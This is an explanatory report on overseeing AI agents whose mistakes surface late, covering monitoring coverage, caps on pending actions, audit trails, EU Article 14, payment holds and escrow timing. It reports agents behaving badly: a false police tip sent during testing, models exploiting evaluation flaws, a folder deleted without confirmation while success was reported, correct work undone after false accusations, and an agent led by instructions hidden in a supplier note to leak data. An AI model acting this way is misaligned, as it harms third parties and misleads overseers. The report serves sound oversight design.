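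Monitoring more of what agents do can shorten the average delay in finding faults more than faster monitoring can. Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Suppose monitoring catches 99 in 100 faults after an hour, and someone finds the remaining one after 90 days. The average delay is then 22.6 hours. Catching the 99 faults in half the time would reduce the average by about half an hour, but halving the share of missed faults would reduce it by almost 11 hours.

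OpenAI's August rules extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For its stronger Astra model, monitoring covered every use with tools.

### Months to notice one false tip

Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police fell outside any such half-hour target. Claude submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it about two months later, told the police on 7 October, and published its report two days after that. Of the 81 days before the police were told, roughly 60 passed before Anthropic found the tip and about three weeks passed afterward.

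Almost all of this delay came from nobody looking at the transcript, and then from the time Anthropic took to tell the police. They called it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October report. Feedback latency added very little, because a web form accepts a submission within seconds and Anthropic could presumably have seen it in the transcript that same day.

Even a monitor that noticed within a minute could not have halted the agent in time, because the harm came from a single submission. But Anthropic could have warned the police that day, before anyone spent time on the tip. The police website had marked the tip as spam, which limited the damage, but that safeguard belonged to the police, not Anthropic.

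Anthropic could have prevented the submission only by checking outgoing forms or by running the test in an environment without internet access. After finding this and other cases, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which also rules out tests that need the real web.

Anthropic could also catch its three earlier incidents only by reviewing the runs afterward, because the models in those evaluations ran without the classifiers and monitoring that it uses for publicly available models. Reading a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had a 97% chance of missing all three incidents.

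Automated review can cover far more transcripts than human reviewers can. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage sweep. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 4,000 working years to read that many. Automated review can also find weaknesses before they cause harm. Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent evaluations and found that models had exploited several mistakes in how staff had set up the test environments, though none had led to a breach of an outside system.

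Review after the event is the only one of these methods that can use a consequence that took months to appear. If a customer disputes a debit on day 59, a reviewer can go back to the original decision, work out what went wrong and search for other cases. This protects later customers, but it helps earlier ones only if the company can still return their money.

### Limiting the number of unknown results

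A limit on outstanding actions works without any judgement about whether an action was good. The agent may have at most a fixed number of actions whose consequences are still unknown, and it can take another only when an earlier result arrives. Little's law gives the fastest steady rate this allows:

maximum action rate = limit ÷ feedback latency

If the refund agent is limited to 500 outstanding refunds and results take 24 hours to arrive, it can make 500 refunds a day instead of 5,760. The other 91% have to wait or go to a person. A monthly spending cap also limits the total, but it resets each month even if the company doesn't yet know how the earlier spending turned out, while a limit on outstanding actions allows new ones only as results come in.

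Actions whose results show up slowly need a separate limit from those whose results show up quickly. If one action in a hundred takes 90 days to show its result, these slow actions would gradually fill a shared limit of 500 actions awaiting results and leave no room for the quick ones. If the slow actions had their own limit of 500, the agent could still take 5.6 of them a day, about a tenth of the 58 it would otherwise take.

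The company can raise the limit as evidence accumulates. If 500 results arrive without a fault, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.6%. If the company doubles the limit each time a full set of results shows no faults, four doublings raise it from 500 to 8,000, more than the refund agent needs. This takes four days if results arrive after 24 hours but eight months if they arrive after 60 days, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to raise the limit based on a proxy.

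A limit on the number of actions doesn't restrict their size. A $50,000 refund uses as much of the allowance as a $15 one, so the company also needs a maximum per refund. If the agent can start copies of itself, all the copies have to share one count, or ten of them will have ten times the allowance.

### Records that outlast the dispute

When a consequence arrives late, someone has to connect it to the action that caused it. The simplest way is to give every action an identifier that also appears in the record of its effect. For a payment, the agent's log, the payment instruction and the line on the customer's statement would all show the same reference. Without one, a company that makes 200 debits of $40 a day can't tell from the amount and date which decision a customer is complaining about.

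The record also has to link actions that depend on one another. Suppose an agent misreads a supplier's contract at its second step. That mistake leads to two more actions, each of which leads to another two, and after five levels 62 actions depend on the misreading. If someone discovers it after 40 days, a chronological list of actions won't distinguish those 62 from thousands of unrelated ones. To make them traceable, the agent's software can store, with each action, the identifiers of the earlier actions whose results it used.

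When one agent delegates to another, the log should contain the whole chain of delegation. Tallam points out that existing authorisation software usually keeps only one member of the chain, often the most recent caller, and so loses the information needed to trace where the authority came from. The log should also show which version of the model acted, what rules applied and what information the agent had, because all three may have changed by the time someone complains.

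Reviewers also need to know that nobody has altered the record. Tallam's design makes tampering detectable and, if some entries are missing, lets an investigator reconstruct part of what happened. This protects the company as well as its customers, because a log the company could have rewritten undetected is poor evidence in a dispute.

Companies should keep such records for longer than the longest period in which somebody can dispute the action. For a consumer ACH debit, that means the two years in which the customer's bank can make a claim, plus enough time to investigate a claim made on the last day. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, its July review could not have found incidents from April.

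Storage space is seldom a reason to delete an agent's transcripts. Even if each of the 146,000 debits in two years involved a run of 131,000 tokens, the text would take up roughly 75 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Privacy is a better reason, since the transcripts may contain customers' addresses, complaints and bank details. A company can limit the privacy risk by deleting most of the conversation early and keeping the identifiers, links and decisions for the full period, but it risks deleting the sentence that would have explained a mistake.

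### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these practices, but only for *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Act doesn't define an AI agent, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Act's general definition of an AI system covers agents, and that the legal duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does and whom it affects. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while a customer service agent that issues refunds generally isn't, unless it is part of a decision on credit or insurance.

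Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and guard against trusting it too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control.

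Article 14 sets no time for these oversight measures. A recruitment agent could reject 300 applicants over a weekend before an overseer stops it on Monday. The overseer's ability to reverse the rejections depends on whether the applicants have received them and whether the employer has filled the jobs. If the agent discriminates against older applicants, the pattern may become visible only after months of decisions. Effective oversight would need a delay before rejections go out or regular reviews of the outcomes, although Article 14 mentions neither.

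Official guidance doesn't yet fill this gap. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents. European standards bodies were drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and aimed to finish it and related standards in the last quarter of 2026. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard implementing Article 14 for systems that act in many steps will have to address the lack of human approval between steps. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways that nobody can trace.

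Providers have more time to prepare than the original law gave them. Most high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

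The Act's separate rules on records will require companies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. If an employer deletes its recruitment agent's logs after six months and a rejected applicant challenges the decision in the eighth, the employer will have little evidence of how the decision was made.

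## When should an action be held before it takes effect?

An employer with good records can find out why its agent rejected an applicant, but by then someone else may have the job. Reviewing actions afterwards may be enough when the reversal window is longer than the exposure window. If a company finds and stops a fault while it can still undo the first faulty action, it can undo all the later ones too.

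The refund agent ran for 26 hours before the bookkeeper stopped it. If the retailer can reclaim a mistaken refund for only twelve hours, every refund from the first 14 hours is final:

actions that can't be undone = action rate × (exposure window − reversal window)

That is 3,360 refunds, of which about 67 are wrong, for a loss of about $1,000.

Even within the window, an action can be hard to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by how hard they are to undo. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo. Some changes, such as renaming a file, have an exact inverse and are usually easy to reverse. If a company ships a customer the wrong item, it can only compensate for the mistake, which always costs something. An e-mail that reveals a secret can't be undone. Better tools can make actions easier to undo, for example by adding a way to cancel or leaving irreversible steps until last, but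 a better model can't do so once the agent has acted.

When the time for undoing an action is too short, the company can hold the action, make it smaller or accept the risk. An agent with 10,000 customers to email can write to 100 first, and one that deletes files can put them in a trash folder for a month. Neither of these steps requires a reviewer, so they often take less work than a hold.

The company shouldn't let the agent decide whether to hold an action. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an instruction that began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking for confirmation and reported success. In another case, a $5 million transfer failed only because the account held too little money. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say that common benchmarks encourage this behaviour. An agent that guesses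 a missing detail correctly gets full marks, while one that stops to check may run out of steps and get none.

### When a hold pays for itself

Let p be the probability that an action is bad, q the chance that the hold catches it, L the loss that the company could not recover afterwards, and c the cost of review and delay. Without a hold, the expected loss is pL. With one, the bad actions that slip through cost p(1 − q)L on average, and every action costs c. The hold is therefore worthwhile when

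p × q × L > c

Suppose an agent pays suppliers by irrevocable transfer and gets 0.2% of payments wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each hold costs $5. For a $5,000 payment, the expected benefit of a hold is 0.002 × 0.6 × 5,000 = $6, which is $1 more than it costs. For a $500 payment, the benefit is only $0.60. The benefit equals the cost when the payment is about $4,170.

L covers only what the company can't get back. If it can usually recover 80% of a mistaken $5,000 payment, L is $1,000 and the benefit falls to $1.20.

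The $5,000 hold also stops being worthwhile if the reviewer catches fewer than half the errors, and the catch rate depends partly on what the reviewer sees. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four kinds of approval prompt. The last column applies their catch rates to the $5,000 payment.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests refused | Median time | Benefit of the hold |
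|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds | $4.50 |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds | $5.67 |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds | $6.75 |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds | $7.58 |

The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Reviewers who see one bad payment in 500 would probably catch a smaller share of them.

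The cost should also include wrongly refused payments. If each one takes $20 to sort out, the refusals under the last prompt add about $2.83 to the cost of every review, and holding the $5,000 payment is no longer worthwhile. But $5 may be too much for the review itself. It covers five minutes of work by someone who earns $60 an hour, while 33 seconds of that person's time costs 55 cents. At that price, and with no cost for delay or wrong refusals, even the $500 payment is worth holding.

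### Many payments with one fault

The formula can give the wrong answer when a company applies it to one payment at a time. Suppose the agent makes 200 payments a day of $500 each. If errors are independent, holding every payment costs $1,000 a day and prevents $120 a day in losses, so the company is right not to hold them.

Now suppose that the errors have a common cause. On one day in 500, the agent works from a corrupted list of bank details and sends all 200 payments to the wrong accounts. The average error rate is still 0.2%, and the formula still rejects a hold on each payment, but the company loses $100,000 in a day. A single $5 check of the list each morning, with the same 60% chance of catching the fault, prevents an average loss of

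0.002 × 0.6 × 100,000 = $120

which is 24 times its cost. The company therefore has to apply the formula to whatever the payments share, such as a list, a rule or a new version of the model.

An agent can also stay below the threshold by splitting a payment. Ten transfers of $500 to one supplier put as much money at risk as one of $5,000, so the threshold should apply to the running total for each payee.

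People also miss harm that comes from a combination of allowed steps. In one scenario that Hossain and colleagues describe, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to include raw invoice rows in the report. Even with the best prompt, participants approved 22 of 80 requests of this general kind.

### The value of waiting for information

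The holds so far give someone time to inspect an action. Waiting can also help because new facts arrive, which economists have shown matters when a choice destroys something irreplaceable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The city could still build the road after waiting, but it couldn't restore the old forest after building the road. A planner who replaces the uncertain future with its average will make such irreversible choices too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

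*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) describes the model, which has two periods. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old records that cost $80 a month to store. There is a 10% chance that an auditor will need them next month, in which case having them is worth $1,000. The company will know by the start of that month whether the auditor needs them.

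| Choice | Expected value over two months |
|---|---|
| Delete now | $80 + $80 = $160 |
| Keep for both months | 10% × $1,000 = $100 |
| Keep for one month, then decide | 90% × $80 + 10% × $1,000 = $172 |

A company that compares only the first two choices deletes the records, but waiting is worth $12 more. The value of the information is the difference between choosing after the facts are known and choosing before:

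E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete]) = 172 − 100 = $72

The value of learning the facts before acting can't be negative, because someone who learns them can still make the same choice. But waiting isn't always right. If storage costs $100 a month, deleting now is worth $200 and waiting only $190. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same condition for business investment, that a firm should commit only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information that waiting would bring.

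If the company keeps the records for a month but learns nothing, the $72 disappears and deleting now is better. Fisher stresses that waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns from it.

Most holds on agents' actions are too short for a reviewer to learn how similar actions turn out. In half an hour, a reviewer can check whether a refund has a matching return, but can't find out whether the customer will complain next week. To find out, the company has to let some actions go ahead and hold the rest until the results are in. For example, an agent that owes a new supplier $5,000 could pay $50 first and wait for the supplier to confirm receipt. If confirmation takes two days, the hold on the other $4,950 has to last at least two days.

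The original results cover all-or-nothing choices and choices whose benefits are proportional to their size. Later economists found cases where the prospect of learning made a larger commitment optimal. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that real exceptions are probably rare. The size of the effect also varies. OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forest itself. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, giving up the chance to learn for a year accounted for more than 75% of what people would have paid.

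### Sorting actions by consequence

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, turned a similar cost-benefit comparison into software that sits between an agent and its tools. For each proposed action, CASEL estimates the probability of failure and the consequence of failure on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies them to get the risk. It can then run the action, verify it with another check, try it in a sandbox (an isolated test copy), ask the user to clarify, seek approval or abstain. It chooses the option with the lowest value of

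share of errors left × risk + computing cost + cost of interrupting someone

The available options depend on whether the action can be reversed. For example, an irreversible action can't run in a sandbox, and approval is only for actions that the agent can't simply reverse.

The table applies this to three actions, each with a 20% chance of failure, using the paper's standard costs. Verification leaves 42% of errors, a sandbox 15% and approval 4%.

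| Action | Consequence | Run | Verify | Sandbox | Seek approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.05 | **0.01** | 0.02 | Not available | Not available |
| Reversible edit | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.04** | Not available |
| Irreversible transfer | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | Not available | **0.06** |

A system that looked only at uncertainty would treat all three actions alike.

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in 20 simulations of 6,000 runs, with 20 actions in each run. Of the actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. A run counted as harmful if at least one failed action had a consequence of 0.45 or more. All the methods in the table except the unchecked agent used the same amount of computing for checks.

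| How the software chose what to check | Harmful runs | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Highest probability of failure | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Highest consequence | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Highest risk (probability × consequence) | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, verification only | 15.5% | 0% |
| CASEL with a risk budget for each run | 11.8% | 4.3% |

Taking consequences into account roughly halved the share of harmful runs, compared with checking whatever was most uncertain. Simply ranking actions by risk did slightly better than CASEL on this measure, but CASEL required about 30% fewer human approvals. The verification-only version did much worse, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from matching the check to the action's reversibility. But that version also lacked the two strongest checks, so the comparison can't show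 how much each difference contributed.

The risk budget limited the total risk of the actions that CASEL ran without a check. It made results worse because early actions used up the budget, and the software then checked harmless actions late in the run. This isn't evidence against the morning check of the bank details, which examines a shared cause instead of adding up separate risks.

In another test, the user's intention was unclear for 10% of actions. Letting CASEL ask a question reduced harmful runs from 19.1% to 8.4%. Asking works well here because checking an action more carefully can't reveal what the user wanted.

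The main weakness is that Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works instead of measuring it. They had not yet run their planned tests with real agents. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, harmful runs tripled to 21%. Even at half effectiveness, approval would catch about 48% of errors, which may be too high.

### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people can catch far fewer. It reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who were using Anthropic's coding agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The benefit of holding a $5,000 payment is $1.36 at a rate of 13.6% and 50 cents at 5%.

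The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic adds that real users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness, since most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows that people read some requests, though some of those rejections surely reflect taste more than danger.

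*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that treats them as a preference and stops asking could remove a check that the user still wants. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both).

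Asking people to approve fewer actions may not make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action, while another set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for things like spending money. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group that set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

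Yan's result partly counters the fatigue argument, because approving each action worked better than setting rules in advance. But 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, since Anthropic's testers did worst after 50.

A company can also have users approve a whole plan instead of each step, as in some products described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026). The paper found that screening actions by risk was the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, and that no product used it. Anthropic's classifier now does something similar, letting routine actions through and blocking those that look destructive or irreversible. In tests described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped.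 Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Holding only irreversible actions can prevent much of the damage an agent might do without delaying its other actions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond when falsely accused of a mistake, and found that they often deleted or reversed correct work. When the software held irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time, these wrongful corrections fell by about 72%, although the agents still often confessed to mistakes they hadn't made.

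A hold works better when software enforces it than when the agent is only told to be careful. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models in simulated office and server work. Their software paused an action only if information was missing, the agent couldn't confirm the current state, or the user hadn't authorised a commitment. It blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, depending on the model, and let 75% to 92% of authorised ones through. With written instructions alone, GPT-4o carried out only one of 24 authorised actions, compared with 19 without them. A model judged whether the user had given permission, so the test doesn't show how well people would review the paused actions.

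### When delay does harm

Holds also slow useful work. Anthropic reports that business users of its classifier produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than users who approve actions themselves. Those users chose to switch to the classifier, so they may already have been more productive. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. If the agent had needed approval at 10:05 p.m., it might have waited all night. The delay a hold causes therefore depends on when the agent asks as well as how long the review takes.

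A delay can also make a check out of date. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, warn that when an agent clicks on a screen, the contents can change between the check and the click. This can happen with payments too. A reviewer might approve a $5,000 transfer when the account holds $6,000, but another payment could reduce the balance to $2,000 before the transfer goes out.

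Waiting sometimes does more damage than the action could. The OECD chapter uses the example of global warming, where postponing a decision avoids unrecoverable spending but allows more irreversible warming. An agent that responds to emergencies faces the same tradeoff on a scale of minutes. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, so a 33-second review of an order to shut down its router would have cost about $5.5 million. Shutting down a healthy router by mistake would have lost the firm some trading, but staff could have switched it back on. Actions that stop harm and are easy to undo, such as pausing a service or freezing outgoing payments, should therefore usually go ahead without a hold.

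## How is a hold built, and how does it fail?

A hold stops an action that needs checking first, and it has five parts. The *trigger* selects which actions to stop. The *reservation* sets aside whatever the action will need, such as money or a hotel room, so that nothing else can use it. The *release* is the decision to let the action go ahead, and the company has to settle in advance who or what can make it. The *expiry* is when the hold ends by itself. The *default* determines whether the software then executes the action or cancels it.

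The retailer's half-hour queue holds every refund, and a bookkeeper, or a program that finds a matching return, can release it. The agent that proposed an action shouldn't be able to release it, because then the hold would not provide an independent check. Holding a payment also reserves the money for it, so an agent with $20,000 and three $5,000 payments on hold can spend only the remaining $5,000.

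### When nobody responds

If a reviewer looks at every held action in time, the default never comes into play. If nobody looks, it alone determines the outcome.

Suppose a company holds 1,000 payments of $5,000, of which 2% are wrong, and 400 of them expire before anyone has seen them. Those 400 include about 8 wrong payments and 392 correct ones. If the software executes them, the company loses $40,000 (assuming it can't recover the money). If the software cancels them and each correct payment takes $20 of work to resubmit, the company loses $7,840. With p for the share of wrong actions, L for the loss from executing one and G for the cost of cancelling a correct one, cancelling is the better default when

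p × L > (1 − p) × G

With these costs, executing and cancelling cost the same on average when about 0.4% of the held payments are wrong. If an agent gets 0.2% of all its payments wrong, executing by default is better when the company holds every payment, but cancelling is better when the trigger picks out payments ten times as likely to be wrong, because 2% of those are wrong. If the held payments are wages and a late one costs $500 to put right, cancelling is better only when more than 9% are wrong.

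Fraudsters can also exploit a rule that executes the action by default. Anyone who knows that the hold lasts four hours and that reviewers go home at five can send a false invoice at six. A company can instead pass an expired hold to a second reviewer, but that reviewer may be away too, so the second hold also needs a default.

### The UK's 72-hour rule

UK law lets banks hold payments to stop *authorised push payment* scams, in which a fraudster tricks people into sending money themselves. A UK bank normally has to deliver a payment by the end of the business day after it receives the order. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) have let the payer's bank delay a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day.

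HM Treasury describes the extension as up to a further 72 hours, but weekends don't count. If a customer orders a payment on a Thursday morning, the normal deadline is the end of Friday and the extended deadline is the end of the following Wednesday, five calendar days later.

The bank can delay the payment only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the order results from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, which is Friday in the example. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK payment firms, explains in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that reasonable grounds need an objective factual basis and go beyond speculation, but the bank doesn't have to know that there was a fraud. A bank may ask questions because a payment is unusual, but that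 alone doesn't justify a delay. Regulation Tomorrow adds that a bank can't use the rule to slow down whole categories of payment.

The FCA expects the money to stay in the customer's account and keep earning interest during the hold, although the customer can't spend it. The bank may use the time only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the recipient's bank. It must release the payment as soon as it establishes that it should, rather than wait for the fourth day.

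The bank must also tell the customer by the end of the next business day that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from them, unless doing so would be unlawful. It must cover any charges and interest the customer owes because of the delay, even if it never makes the payment. It doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment.

The rule sets no default outcome for when a delay ends. Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they still suspected fraud on the fourth day but had found no more evidence. The FCA replied that a delay doesn't change the conditions under which a bank can refuse a payment. If the customer never answers, the bank must therefore decide by the deadline whether to make or refuse the payment.

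The rule offers little protection against the mistakes of AI agents. If an agent misreads an invoice and pays the wrong supplier, nobody has been dishonest, so the bank can't use the rule to delay the payment. The rule might apply if a fraudster's hidden instructions led the agent to pay. It doesn't cover card payments or payments abroad, and larger businesses can agree with their bank that it won't apply to them.

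### What the rule has achieved

There is little evidence of the delay rule's effect. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, mainly covers the regulator's requirement that banks reimburse victims and treats the delay rule only as background. Eight payment firms reported that since 2023 they had started to hold or pause payments they considered high-risk. Six were among the 12 firms that had not signed an earlier voluntary code on reimbursement, and only two were among the 11 that had. This suggests that firms introduced holds because they would now have to pay for more of their customers' losses, although the researchers call their classification of the firms' answers subjective.

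Frontier Economics also found that the value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after October 2024. It attributed the fall at least partly to compulsory reimbursement, which began on 7 October, 23 days before the delay rule. Because the two changes came so close together, the timing of the fall can't show how much the holds contributed.

Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to these scams rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. The figures come from the trade body UK Finance, whose annual report counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. If UK Finance counts the same way in its half-year figures, some of those losses may come from scams that began much earlier.

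There is some evidence about the burden holds place on honest customers. One firm told regulators that after the reimbursement policy began, it held more payments but resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones. The UK's financial ombudsman reported relatively few complaints about delays. Another firm worried more about businesses, because their held payments might be wages.

Banks should already have better evidence, because the FCA expects them to record the grounds for each delay, its length, the value of the payment and whether they eventually made the payment. Combined with later fraud reports, these records could show how many scams the holds stopped and how many genuine payments they delayed. In 2024, the FCA planned to collect such data through its ordinary supervision before proposing a permanent system.

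### Holding the money and the room

A UK bank holds only money, but a purchase often needs a second hold because the seller has to keep the item available while the buyer's payment waits. The August 2026 draft of Mohammadkhani and colleagues' Agentic Settlement Protocol addresses this with *authorise-and-capture escrow*. The buyer's agent authorises a payment, and a blockchain program called the escrow holds the money. When the seller confirms the order, the company that runs the system (the operator) *captures* the payment, which means the escrow pays the seller.

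Suppose an agent books a $300 hotel room. The operator asks the hotel's booking system to hold a room, and the hotel agrees to hold it until 15:00. The operator then works backwards from that time to set two earlier deadlines, and puts all three times in the offer before the agent signs it.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The hotel holds the room and the agent receives the offer |
| 14:02 | The agent authorises the payment and the escrow takes the $300 |
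| 14:53 | Last moment at which the operator may ask the hotel to confirm |
| 14:58 | Latest time by which the hotel's payment should be final |
| 14:59 | If the escrow hasn't paid the hotel, the buyer can take the money back |
| 15:00 | The hotel releases the room |

The three deadlines are 14:53 for confirmation, 14:59 for the money and 15:00 for the room. The gap between the first two has to be longer than a safety margin:

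M = Tₛ + Tᵢ + T_f + δ

The draft allows 60 seconds for the operator to send the payment instruction after deciding to capture (Tₛ), 120 seconds for the blockchain to include it (Tᵢ), and 30 seconds for the largest difference between the systems' clocks (δ, delta). It gives no figure for T_f, the time from inclusion until the payment is final, but it puts M at under five minutes, which leaves less than 90 seconds for T_f. With M rounded up to five minutes, a payment for a room confirmed at 14:53 is final by 14:58, a minute before the buyer could take the money back.

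Without these gaps, the two holds can end in the wrong order. If the escrow returned the money at 14:30 and the hotel confirmed the room at 14:40, the hotel would have a booking that nobody had paid for. If the hotel released the room at 14:30 and the escrow kept the money until 15:00, the buyer would have no room and couldn't use the $300 to book another for half an hour. Ending both holds at 15:00 wouldn't help, because the hotel could confirm at 14:59:50 and the buyer could take the money back before the payment got through.

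In the example, the buyer can take back the money at 14:59, a minute before the hotel releases the room. This does no harm because the operator can't ask for a confirmation after 14:53.

The default is to cancel. If the operator does nothing, anyone can make the escrow return the money to the buyer after 14:59, even if both the operator and the buyer's own agent have stopped working. The operator can suspend new payments in an emergency but can't block these returns.

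A long network failure can still outlast the margin. If the payment instruction goes out at 14:53 but the blockchain doesn't include it until 15:05, the escrow rejects it, and the hotel has confirmed a room without being paid. The draft makes the operator cover this loss, so the hotel depends on the operator being able to pay. A margin of 20 minutes would make such losses rarer but move the confirmation deadline to before 14:39. A seller that holds items for less time than the margin can't use this kind of escrow.

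The draft also appears to leave a small gap at the 14:53 deadline. The escrow rejects a payment if the hotel's confirmation is dated after the deadline, but the operator may request a confirmation until the last second. If it sent a request at 14:52:58 and the hotel's system took five seconds to reply, the hotel would have confirmed the room but the escrow would reject the payment. The operator could prevent this by ending its requests early enough for the slowest normal reply to arrive before the deadline.

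Even if all three deadlines hold, the buyer doesn't know yet whether the room is any good. For travel, the draft has the escrow pay when the seller confirms the booking, not after the trip. Refunds then follow the seller's rules, and by default the escrow allows them for 30 days or until the seller's cancellation period ends, whichever is later. If an agent books in June for 20 September, with cancellation allowed until 18 September, the escrow's refund window closes two days before the stay. A guest who arrives to find no room has to claim against the hotel directly. The refund window is one of the terms in the offer, so a careful agent would look for an offer whose window extends past the stay.

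The protocol is still a design, with no measured results. Mohammadkhani and colleagues plan to test it on thousands of simulated purchases while deliberately causing faults, such as network failures and duplicate messages. These tests should show whether payments arrive within the margin.

### Working during a hold

While one action is on hold, an agent can continue with tasks that don't depend on it. Suppose an agent is organising a team's trip to a conference and has nine ten-minute tasks left when its company puts a one-hour hold on the hotel payment. Three of the tasks depend on the hotel: booking transfers to it, sending staff the address and having equipment delivered there. If the agent stops work during the hold, it finishes after 150 minutes. If it suspends only those three tasks, it can do the other six during the hour and finish after 90 minutes, the same as without a hold.

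To suspend every task that depends on a held payment, the software needs a record of which tasks depend on which. If it records these links when the agent plans its tasks, it can follow them forward from the payment to find every task it should suspend. The same links help an investigator trace a mistake.

Some dependencies don't appear in such links. Booking flights doesn't use the hotel's address, but it may draw on the same travel budget as the hotel. If the software has set aside money for the hotel, the agent can book flights with the rest. Otherwise, the flights have to wait too.

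The agent can also prepare a suspended task without completing it. For example, it can write the message to staff but leave it unsent, so that finishing the task after the release takes a few seconds instead of ten minutes. If the company refuses the payment, the agent has wasted some computing time but has nothing to retract.

When the hold ends, the software should check the payment and the suspended tasks against current conditions before it runs them. The room may now cost $340, or a colleague may have cancelled the trip. The agent's own work may also have changed the situation. While booking flights, it might have learned that the conference had moved across the city, so the approved payment for the original hotel would be a mistake. If a condition is no longer met, the action should go back to the reviewer. To avoid a second hold over a small change, the reviewer can approve a range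 at the start, such as any price up to $320.

### Acting first and compensating later

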